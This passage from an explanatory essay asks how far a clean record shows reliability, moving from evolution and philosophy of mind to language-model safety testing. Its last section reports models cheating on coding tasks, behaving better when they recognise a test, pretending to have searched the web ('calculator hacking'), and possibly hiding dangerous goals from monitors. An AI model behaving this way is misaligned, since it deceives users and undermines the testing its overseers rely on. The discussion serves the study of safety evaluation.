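| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 16,500 | 1 in 24,600 |
| None | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

In the third row, the population loses a defence almost as easily as it gains one. Mutations that break a gene are also much more common than mutations that build a useful one, so a defence against such a rare danger will probably decay.

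Evidence from cells fits this account. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that species with larger effective populations copy their DNA more accurately, with mutation rates roughly inversely proportional to effective population size. Selection can also stop improving a trait when improvements are still available. Venkataram, Monasky and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection*, followed populations of the bacterium *E. coli* whose protein-making machinery worked poorly. The machinery improved at first but stalled before it fully recovered, because mutations that improved other parts of the cell spread instead.

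The failure rate at the drift barrier is still low by engineering standards. With human generations of 25 years, 1 death in 20,000 per generation is about one in 4.4 billion hours of life, a lower rate than the one failure in a billion hours that regulators allow for aircraft systems. In large animals, the disadvantages of extra strength will often stop improvement long before genetic drift does. In the bone example, they stopped it at one fracture in 150 animals.

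### Disasters that strike everyone

A population can survive accidents that kill one animal in a thousand each generation but not a flood that drowns every animal at once, even if both kill the same number on average. Suppose a defence reduces the number of offspring its owners have by 1%, and a disaster once in 1,000 generations kills every animal without it. Half of a population of 10,000 has the defence at the start. After 1,000 generations without a disaster, animals without the defence outnumber those with it by about 23,000 to 1, so probably none of the defended animals are left, and the disaster wipes out the population. If the danger had instead killed one undefended animal in 1,000 every generation, the defence would still have disappeared, but the population would have survived.

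Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events…*, simulated this with birds that nest in reeds. Low nests are safer from predators, but a flood destroys every nest below a height of 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the top of the reeds. In years without a flood, a nest on the ground has a relative success of 1, and a nest just above flood level has 0.6. With a 5% chance of a flood each year, the ground nest's average success is 0.95, still much better than 0.6. But long-term growth depends on multiplying the success of each generation, so if birds breed only once and a flood covers the whole nesting area, a single flood reduces the ground-nesters' numbers to zero.

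In the simulations, birds evolved to nest on the ground when floods hit only part of the population or when each bird nested several times in its life. These populations did well until floods became more frequent or more widespread, and then they were liable to die out. When floods were common and hit the whole population, birds evolved to nest just above the usual flood level, so higher floods threatened them. When floods hit the whole population but were rare, and birds had few chances to nest, ground-nesters often replaced high-nesters in the long gaps between floods, and many populations died out when the next flood came.

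King and Masel (2007), in *The Evolution of Bet-Hedging Adaptations to Rare Scenarios*, likewise warn that selection may be too weak to produce the best strategy for conditions a population rarely meets. Long survival without a disaster is therefore poor evidence that a population has a defence against it, and the population may have lost its defence because the disaster was absent for so long.

### Protected parts decay

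Defences can also decay because another defence makes them less necessary. Denny and Blanchette (2000) discuss measurements of limpet shells, which have to withstand breaking waves. The safest shell would have its peak in the centre and a height of 53% of its length. Most limpets have the peak well forward and a height of only 34%. Denny attributes this to the limpets' grip on the rock, which is so strong that shell shape makes little difference to which of them the waves sweep away.

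The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank calls the general effect the paradox of robustness. The main example in Frank (2007), *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, is a receptor, a molecule on a cell that should respond to one kind of molecule and ignore similar ones. The receptor can bind the wrong molecules less tightly, by an amount δ, and it can wait for a time τ before it signals, so that most of the wrong ones have already fallen off. A right molecule stays bound that long with probability e^(−τ) and a wrong one with probability e^(−(1+δ)τ), so a wrong molecule is e^(δτ) times less likely to set off a signal.

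Neither method is free. A longer wait loses some correct signals, and telling molecules apart has a cost c. If false signals do harm b, the receptor's value to the animal can be written as

e^(−cδ) × [e^(−τ) − b e^(−(1+δ)τ)].

With c = 0.1 and b = 1, the best values are δ ≈ 4.0 and τ ≈ 0.40. If b rises to 10 and the waiting time cannot change, δ evolves to 9.7, and a wrong molecule is 50 times less likely to signal than a right one. If δ and τ can both evolve, δ rises only to 6.6 and τ rises to 0.66, but a wrong molecule is 76 times less likely to signal. The whole system is better, although the receptor is worse at telling molecules apart than it would have been without the longer wait. If the waiting time then returned to 0.40, a wrong molecule would be only 14 times less likely to signal.

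In 2007, Frank had no doubt about the logic but did not know how much it had mattered in the history of life. In *Robustness and complexity* (2023), he still found it hard to name compelling examples in biology, and his best case was computer storage. Once engineers had systems that spread copies of data across many disks, they could use cheaper disks that failed more often.

*Parental care results in a greater mutation load* (Pascoal, Shimadzu and colleagues, 2023) offers some biological support. The researchers bred burying beetles for 20 generations, letting parents care for their larvae in some populations and removing the parents before hatching in others. They then mated brothers with sisters for up to eight generations, which exposes harmful mutations that a healthy second copy of the gene would hide. When larvae received no care during this inbreeding, family lines from the cared-for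 populations died out faster than the others, but there was no clear difference when larvae received care. This suggests that care had let harmful mutations build up while hiding their effects. However, beetles from the populations without care had also adapted to life without parents, which may explain part of the difference.

Adding a layer of protection may not bring a lasting benefit. *Evolutionary layering and the limits to cellular perfection* (2012) argues that fitness often returns to its earlier level as the older parts decay, leaving the cell more complicated but no better adapted. The animal then depends on the new layer, so its good record is no reason to think it could do without that layer.

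### Vitamin C

Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans cannot. According to Nesse and colleagues, random mutations disabled the gene for making it in human ancestors millions of years ago, when a diet rich in fruit made the gene unnecessary. Every human is therefore at risk of scurvy, which is caused by a lack of the vitamin.

While the diet supplied enough vitamin C, a working copy of the gene gave no advantage, so chance alone determined whether the population kept it. Suppose an effective population of 10,000 carried 20,000 copies of the gene, and mutation disabled one copy in 100,000 each generation. A new disabled copy would then arise about every five generations, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading to everyone. On average, the population would lose the working gene after about 100,000 generations. A larger population would produce more disabled copies, but each would have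 a proportionally smaller chance of spreading, so the average wait would be the same.

Nobody in those generations would have had reason to suspect a problem. The failure appeared when people lived for months without fresh food, as sailors did on long voyages. As with the software from Ariane 4, the long record of success came from conditions in which the flaw could not cause harm.

Other traits have become harmful because conditions changed. A taste for sugar, salt and fat was useful when these were scarce, but it now contributes to obesity and heart disease. Selection may eventually correct this, but people's diets have changed far faster than their genes can.

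### Bodies and machines

Nesse and colleagues compared ten sources of failure in bodies and machines, including poor design, faulty assembly and unsuitable conditions. They had hoped to find a common framework, but concluded that the differences outweighed the similarities. One difference is that engineers choose a machine's purpose and can test whether the machine achieves it. Natural selection has no such purpose, and it favours genes that spread, even when they harm health. In male primates, for example, testosterone suppresses the immune system and encourages risk-taking, which helps explain why males die younger.

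Whether an evolved system is adequate depends on the purpose people judge it by. Photosynthesis typically turns 1% to 2% of the sun's energy into plant matter, while commercial solar cells turn 15% to 20% into electricity. A leaf does poorly if the purpose is to convert as much sunlight as possible, but a solar cell cannot repair itself or make sugar.

Engineers can also test for conditions that have not yet occurred, and redesign a machine after one serious failure. Evolution may need thousands of generations to make a comparable change, and there are some changes it cannot make. But bodies often keep working after damage. Several overlapping systems control blood pressure, for example, so a fault in one need not be fatal. Nesse and colleagues say that machines, by contrast, tend to fail completely outside their design conditions. That contrast seems too sharp, since a disk array can keep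 running when one of its disks fails.

The difference in purpose matters most in old age. Genes that cause disease late in life persist because most past carriers died of something else first. Human ancestors walked upright for millions of years, yet knee and back pain are still common. That history is good evidence that knees can carry a young adult through the years of raising children, but much weaker evidence that they will carry the same person comfortably at eighty, because few people lived that long and selection hardly acted on those who did.

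## Human reasoning: whether survival shows that minds are reliable

Natural selection acted on human brains. People who kept misjudging where the water was, or which animals were dangerous, left fewer children, so perhaps people today can trust the minds they inherited. An induction is an inference from past cases to new ones, such as expecting the next red berry to taste like the last. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, remarked that creatures who always get their inductions wrong tend to die before reproducing.

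Quine did not think this settled much about science. Induction depends on a sense of which things are alike, and he thought natural selection produced the inborn part of that sense. But in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that science gradually moves away from the inborn sense. For example, a whale looks like a shark, but biologists group it with cows.

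Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, set out the argument from survival in detail. In a shortened form, it runs:

1. To survive and reproduce, people have to act on the world around them.
2. Their beliefs guide those actions.
3. True beliefs generally guide actions better than false ones.
4. Beliefs depend on brain structures that people partly inherit.
5. Natural selection, the main force in evolution, removes structures that tend to produce false beliefs.
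6. People have therefore inherited brains that produce mostly true beliefs.

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Stich objected to the argument that survival shows minds are reliable. Natural selection need not produce the best possible minds or bodies, so people could have unreliable minds even if true beliefs always helped them survive and reproduce. He also denied that true beliefs always help, because people who follow a cautious rule that is often mistaken can leave more descendants than people who follow an accurate one. Someone who treats every strange-tasting plant as poisonous will usually be wrong, but will lose only a meal each time.

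### Why most alarms can be false

*The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* explains panic with an example from the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse. An impala hears a noise behind a bush that is too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. Suppose that fleeing does the impala one unit of harm, in energy and lost feeding, and that staying when there is a lion does 100 units. If p is the chance of a lion, staying does 100p units of harm on average, so fleeing is better whenever p is above 1%. When p is only just above 1%, about 99 flights in 100 are needless.

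The share of alarms that are false depends on how well the animal can tell lions from other causes of noise. Suppose one noise in 100 comes from a lion. Suppose also that the loudness of lion noises and of harmless noises each follows a bell curve, and that lion noises are two standard deviations louder on average. The table compares two rules over 10,000 noises.

| Rule | Lions missed | Needless flights | All mistakes | Total cost |
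|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flee if a lion is more likely than not | 90 | 5 | 95 | 9,000 |
| Flee if the chance of a lion is above 1% | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 | 3,200 |

The cautious rule makes about 17 times as many mistakes, and 95% of its alarms are false, but it does about a third as much harm. If hearing were sharp enough that lions sounded louder by four standard deviations, the rule would miss only two lions and cause 225 needless flights.

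Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies this reasoning to pain, vomiting, coughing and anxiety, which do little harm compared with the disasters they can prevent. Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle apply it to human judgement in their error management theory. When one kind of mistake has long been more harmful than the other, they expect evolution to have biased people towards the less harmful one. For example, people tend to judge an approaching sound to be closer than it is, which gives them extra time to get out of the way.

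But caution does not require a false belief. Someone who insures a house against fire doesn't believe it will burn down. An impala could likewise correctly register a 5% chance of a lion and still run. The accurate estimate would also serve it better than a false belief in other decisions, such as whether to cross the same ground to reach water in a drought.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined an animal that survives because it sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, according to a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019). If the animal misjudged every distance this way, it would fall short when it jumped across a stream. The comment also cites real cases, collected by Adrienne Prettyman, in which systematic errors in human vision help people tell things apart. Still, Boudry and Vlerick say that directly useful false beliefs have proved hard to find. They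 quote Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett's judgement that survival's "exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

### Plantinga's argument

Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, drew a much more sceptical conclusion in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). His target was naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like one. In outline, he argued:

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human minds are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate.
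2. Anyone who accepts both should therefore stop believing that their mind is reliable.
3. They should then also stop believing everything their mind has led them to believe, including evolution and naturalism.

The argument for step 1 is that selection rewards behaviour, and false beliefs can produce the same behaviour as true ones. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who wants a tiger to eat him. Whenever Paul sees a tiger, he runs away to look for one more likely to eat him, because he thinks this one probably won't. His false belief offsets his desire, so he survives.

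Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, reply that selection can act only on variants that have arisen. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them with machine guns, which would work better, because no zebra ever had a machine gun. Plantinga would have to show that whole systems of useful false beliefs were available to human ancestors, not just that such systems are imaginable.

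They also reject the inference that truth makes no difference because selection acts only on behaviour. If a forecaster already knows that a storm is coming, a low barometer reading adds nothing to the forecast of rain, but low readings and rain still go together. Similarly, once we know that a belief produces useful behaviour, its truth may add nothing to its chance of spreading. True beliefs may still spread more often, because they produce useful behaviour more often.

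Boudry and Vlerick illustrate the connection with a mushroom. Believing that it is safe leads a person to eat it whether or not the belief is true, but eating it benefits them only if the belief is true. An animal that already relies on beliefs to decide what to do still needs them, even though, as Plantinga points out, bacteria thrive without any. Birds likewise need their wings even though worms manage without them.

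Paul's mistakes would also have to cancel out by luck each time he made a new decision based on the same beliefs and desires. A man who wants a tiger to eat him may, for example, let his fire go out at night or camp beside a tiger's trail.

Step 2 has a separate problem, because people can have good reason to believe that an improbable event happened. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full pack is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it and looks at it has no reason to doubt that they hold it, or that the pack was full. Likewise, even if evolution was unlikely to produce reliable minds, people could have other reasons to believe that their minds are reliable. Fitelson and Sober add that Plantinga defines a reliable mind as one whose beliefs are mostly true. Someone who gives up the claim that 90% of their beliefs are true can still hold that half are, and certainly doesn't have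 to give up every belief.

Plantinga (2003), in *Probability and defeaters*, admitted an error in a preliminary argument that Fitelson and Sober had criticized, but held that his main argument was unaffected. He could answer the card example by pointing out that the person trusts their eyes to read the card, while his argument puts eyes and reasoning in doubt together. Fitelson and Sober's reply to step 1 is therefore more important, because if evolution does not make reliability improbable, his argument gives no reason to doubt either.

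### Fitness against truth

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, has tried to show mathematically that evolution favours inaccurate perception. He compares what people see to icons on a computer desktop, which are useful because they hide what is happening inside the machine. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, were among the first to test this idea in evolutionary games. In such games, simulated animals with different ways of perceiving compete for resources, and those that gather the most value have the most offspring. Animals that saw how much a resource was worth to them drove out those that saw how much of it there was.

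Useful perception can differ from accurate perception because more is not always better. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez illustrates the model with bananas that go from green through yellow to black and are best in the middle. An animal sees each banana as one of four signals and always picks the banana with the highest-ranking signal. If the signals have to follow the order from green to black, the best arrangement scores an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the top signal can mean "about yellow" and the bottom one "very green or very black", the average rises to 0.67. However, much of this gap comes from the rule for choosing. An animal that saw the colours in order and was free to prefer yellow would not choose a black banana over a yellow one.

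In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues turned the result into a theorem. Their illustration has three foods, which we can suppose smell either sweet or sour:

| Food | Share of all food | Value | Chance of smelling sweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 |

Suppose an animal has to choose between a sweet-smelling food and a sour-smelling one. Using the "truth" strategy, the animal works out the most likely food behind each smell and compares their values. The sweet one is most likely B and the sour one is most likely C, which is worth less, so the animal picks the sweet one. Using the "fitness" strategy, it averages the values of all the foods each smell could come from, weighted by their probability. By Bayes' rule, the sour one has a 20% chance of being the valuable food A, compared with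 8% for the sweet one. The sour one is therefore worth 6.6 on average, compared with 5 for the sweet one, so the animal picks the sour one.

The example shows that acting only on one's best guess is foolish, but it does not show that accuracy is a disadvantage. Both strategies have access to the correct probability of each food given each smell, but the losing one leaves most of this information unused.

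According to the theorem, if an animal has n possible percepts, the fitness strategy strictly beats the truth strategy for at least (n − 3)/(n − 1) of all possible payoffs and priors, which is 78% for ten percepts and 98% for a hundred. The fitness strategy never does worse on average, because Prakash and colleagues define it as choosing the highest expected payoff. But the percentages are doubtful, because the proof takes the chance that both strategies favour the same percept to be 2/(n − 1), which gives an impossible probability of 2 when there are two percepts. The proof also treats the two choices as unrelated, although both strategies look for valuable food.

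A critic on Leiter Reports objected that the simulations compare accurate perception of payoffs with accurate perception of resources, so accurate perception wins either way. Hoffman replied, in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), that percepts represent neither payoffs nor the world accurately, and need only bring higher payoffs than a competitor's do. His theorem does not establish this, though it may be true, because its winning strategy calculates expected payoffs exactly.

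### One task or many

The most damaging criticism is that animals use the same eyes for many purposes. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water. If the frog saw only "good for eggs" and "bad for eggs", it could not tell very fresh pools from very salty ones. That would matter only when the frog needed food and the best larvae lived in fresh water.

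They repeated the simulations with 11 amounts of a resource, which each animal saw as either red or green. They counted an animal's perception as accurate if every amount it saw in one colour was smaller than every amount it saw in the other. With a single task, accurate perception was the most common kind at the end of only 8% of the runs. This rose to more than half of the runs with 200 tasks and 97% with 2,000.

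This standard of accuracy is low, since most of the winners could only distinguish small amounts from large ones. The result also holds only if perception stays the same when the goal changes. Psychologists disagree about how far this is true of humans, though visual illusions suggest that it often is. For example, two equal lines can still look unequal after you measure them.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a more general result for animals with fixed perception. Selection favours keeping the distinctions that affect success in at least some of the animal's tasks, within the limits of its senses' capacity. Distinctions that affect no task can disappear without reducing the animal's success. Hoffman's result is the case with only one task. As tasks become more varied, perception has to preserve more of the world's structure.

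Like fixed perception, a belief can serve many goals. A person relies on the same belief about where a river is whether they want to drink, fish, wash or avoid drowning, and a false belief that helps with one of these goals will probably hinder another.

### Which beliefs survival has tested

Premise 3 of the argument from survival is therefore plausible for beliefs that people use often and for many purposes, and that do real harm when they are wrong. A hunter who throws ten stones a day for 20 years sees where 73,000 stones land, and goes hungry if he judges them badly. His ancestors did much the same for thousands of generations. People have good reason to trust their sense of how a thrown stone moves, at least for stones of ordinary size and speed.

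The same history almost never tested beliefs about remote things. Over a 30-kilometre walk, the curve of the Earth makes the path less than three centimetres longer than a straight line. A tribe that believed the Earth was flat would have found its way home as well as one that knew it was round. Dawn comes at the same time whether people think the Sun moves or the Earth turns. These mistakes didn't affect survival, so survival is no evidence that people would have avoided them.

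Frequent use and high stakes do not show that people's reasoning is reliable if they cannot see which of their decisions were wrong. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years. Most patients with ordinary illnesses recover anyway, and each recovery looked like a success. Doctors and patients were therefore unlikely to detect that a treatment was useless, even though they had strong reasons to care about the result.

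People who learn from their own experience also tend to underweight rare dangers. Fitelson and Sober expect evolved minds to be best at practical matters that affect survival and worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. But they point out that some methods may work in both areas. For example, if every tiger is dangerous and this is a tiger, then this is dangerous, and the same form of inference is valid in quantum physics. We cannot infer from survival which other habits of thought work in both.

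### Checking reasoning with reasoning

People trust astronomy because its predictions come true, not because their ancestors survived. Boudry and Vlerick accuse Plantinga of a "foundationalist fallacy", the assumption that nothing built on slightly unreliable minds can be reliable. Scientists use instruments, mathematics, written records and each other's criticism to find mistakes that unaided minds make. For example, biologists came to accept Darwin's theory despite the human tendency to think that each species has a fixed essence.

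But people also use reasoning to choose the instruments and interpret the results, so using them to test reasoning seems circular. Such tests can still help, because a mind can catch its own errors. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. They can find the mistake themselves by adding up the prices, because a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together.

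A check is useful if it would probably have failed had the reasoning been wrong. Suppose an astronomer predicts the minute at which an eclipse will begin. Even someone who knew the right day would have only a 1 in 1,440 chance of guessing the minute, and the astronomer's beliefs cannot affect when the eclipse begins, so a correct prediction is strong evidence for the method. Rereading an argument and finding it convincing again is a weak check, because whatever made it convincing the first time can do so again even if the argument is wrong.

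Several people checking each other's reasoning are better than one, but perhaps not by much, because they may share an intuition that hides the same errors from all of them. The 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs even though the programmers had worked separately, and all human reviewers have similar brains. An instrument or an experiment can be a more independent check than another expert because it may not depend on the same intuitions.

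None of this would satisfy someone who doubts everything at once. Checking an eclipse prediction requires eyes to read the clock, and memory and arithmetic to compare the time with the prediction. If all of these were badly unreliable, people might believe that their checks had succeeded when they had failed. Fitelson and Sober accept that evolutionists cannot answer doubt on this scale, but neither can theists, who must use their own reasoning to conclude that a truthful God designed it. Plantinga's argument therefore gives no special reason to prefer theism.

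More limited doubts about human reasoning can be answered one subject at a time. When predictions about a subject could fail but often succeed, people have evidence for their reasoning that does not depend on how their ancestors lived. Some philosophical questions offer neither this evidence nor evidence from survival. For example, whether numbers exist independently of anyone thinking about them made no difference to who survived, and it is hard to name an observation that would expose a wrong answer. People could have been wrong about this throughout human history without any noticeable consequences.

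## Language models: no sign of trouble in testing and use

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. Language models have no long track record, so their developers rely on tests before release and on what people notice afterwards. A model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one.

Suppose testers send a new model 3,000 prompts and see no harmful answer. By the rule of three, up to 1 prompt in 1,000 may still produce one. If 200 million people each send the model five prompts a day, it answers a billion prompts a day, and up to a million of those answers may be harmful. To lower that limit to one a day, testers would need three billion answers with no harmful ones among them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that real test sets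 typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts.

Testers often choose difficult prompts, so ordinary use may go better than this limit suggests. But nobody can say how much better without knowing how the test prompts differ from the ones people will send.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a way to learn more from a test with no failures. They estimate the chance that a prompt will produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did, and call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. For example, a model may refuse a request for a dangerous recipe 9,999 times in 10,000 and give the recipe once.

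Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually include worse ones. To predict how much worse, they give each prompt with elicitation probability p a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which is higher for riskier prompts. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that at high scores the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

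ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n prompts should have a score near the ψ at which S(ψ) = 1/n, so extending the fitted line gives a forecast for any n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst prompt has an elicitation probability of 10^-4 and the tenth worst 10^-6. The worst of 100 prompts would have roughly the same probability as the tenth worst of 1,000. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 therefore shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, every further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third of its remaining value.

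| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

If testers took one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing a bad one would be about 1 in 6,000. With 100,000 prompts, it would be about 1 in 10. The chance grows about 600 times with only 100 times as many prompts because the larger set contains prompts riskier than any in the test.

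To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then made forecasts from small samples and checked them against larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are the more dangerous mistake because they falsely reassure people. The typical error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more.

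Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. Its predictions of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion a day is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they could not check because generating the billions of answers needed for comparison would be too expensive. They also assumed that users send the same kinds of prompts as testers, but people who want a dangerous recipe will change their wording after a refusal. Testers also have to know which behaviour worries them before they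 can measure how likely it is.

In September 2026, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approached rare behaviour in stages instead of extrapolating to it. They begin with random prompts, keep the ones with the worst answers, and alter those slightly to make a new set, rejecting any alteration whose answer is less bad than the level already reached. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages lead to answers as bad as the worst 1 in 1,000 from random prompts. If 40 of the next 100 answers then count as failures, the estimated failure rate is

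0.1³ × 0.4 = 1 in 2,500.

Eshra and colleagues looked for extremely long answers, which waste computing power, in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten models that anyone can download. They also looked for endless repetition in the downloadable models. They needed as few as 200 prompts to find a failure, while random testing would take about 2,500.

The method gains this efficiency by using unrealistic prompts. It takes random points in a mathematical space and converts them into strings of word fragments that few people would type. The estimated rates also varied a lot depending on how the prompts were made. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the rates as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

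### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used real prompts instead. They took conversations that people had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model to test the forecasts based on the simulated replies. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

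When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only banned content. For categories of banned content, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. Difficult prompts can show that a model is able to misbehave, but they were a poor guide to whether users would see more or less misbehaviour.

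The simulation did not clearly forecast better than the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average by the measure Williams and colleagues had chosen beforehand. It did do better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The previous model's record was a good forecast as long as the new model behaved like the old one, but whether it will is what people want to find out before a release.

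Williams and colleagues also predicted, before looking at the results, that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 at a rate of about 0.003% (1 in 33,000) or more. Their automated audit of real conversations found none. By the rule of three, ruling out such a rate takes about 100,000 conversations if the audit notices every case. A behaviour just below the threshold would still occur about 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

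The researchers had only one real example to test whether the audit would detect something new. GPT-5.1 had started using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web, which they call "calculator hacking". The audit found this behaviour in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, so it would have given them a warning before release. They accept that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence of how likely the audit is to detect others.

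The forecast for calculator hacking was also the least accurate. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live product, probably because the two used different software to generate replies. Without such differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the software, but the forecast shows that a test can be very wrong even when every prompt in it came from a real user.

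Reproducing the conditions is harder still when a model works as an agent, editing files, running programs and sending requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, much as physicists could get some of their evidence about RHIC only by running it. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the responses from the files and networks. They then asked another model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. After the simulating model got access to the original session, the code and past responses, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

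Even a perfect simulation can reveal only what happens in the conversations it replays. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Models that recognise tests

A clean test result is also weak evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. They could often recognize a test by its format, for instance when the prompt looked like an exam question. In tests of its honesty and obedience, GPT-5.2 also mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real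 conversations. Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on every measure, and this similarity is one of the best reasons to use them.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real, and it detects 99% of tests. If it passes 10,000 tests, only about 100 of them could have exposed the problem. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use is therefore 1 in 33 rather than 1 in 3,300, and the test was not severe in Mayo's sense, despite the number of prompts.

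A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks, or change its behavior if it does. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an experiment in which a model did change its behavior. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, the trained model cheated much less when the instructions described the task as a test for cheating. The same description made no significant difference before this training. Such a test would therefore have made the trained model look more honest than it was.

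### The record of earlier models

If tests before release are so limited, developers can also look at how their earlier models behaved in years of heavy use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, used such a record in assessing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily itself but released to only a few customers. The danger it considered was that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them in ways that lead to serious harm later, for instance by falsifying safety research. Part of the case for a low risk was what Anthropic calls a continuity argument:

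1. Earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, were not able to hide dangerous goals reliably over a huge volume of use.
2. If any of them had consistently pursued such goals, people would therefore have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody saw any.
4. Anthropic's way of making models therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
5. Mythos Preview resembles the earlier models in the ways that matter for this, so it probably has no such goals either.

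Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability than earlier releases. It also named two ways the argument could fail. Somebody might have corrupted the new model's training data, so that it no longer resembled earlier models. Or a model might hide its goals by never doing anything that could get it caught, in which case good behaviour would not be evidence of good goals. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would have expected clumsier models to have tried it earlier and failed. Based on this argument and other evidence, such as monitoring during training, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

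The argument depends on step 2, which is a claim about the probability of detection. If testing and use would have revealed a model's dangerous goals 90% of the time, a clean record is ten times as likely from a model without such goals as from a model with them. If they would have revealed the goals only 10% of the time, a clean record is just 1.1 times as likely. Clean records from several earlier models add less evidence than they seem to, because the same company trained and monitored them all. A blind spot that hid the problem in one model could have hidden it in the others, just as separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

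The argument also gets weaker as models improve. Good behaviour by the older models counts as evidence because they were too limited to hide much. Once a model can hide its goals, its own good behaviour adds little evidence. Anthropic then has to rely on the older models, and each new release resembles them less. Waymo's past miles similarly become weaker evidence when its software changes, although a car's software does not also get better at concealing its faults.

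### Four incidents

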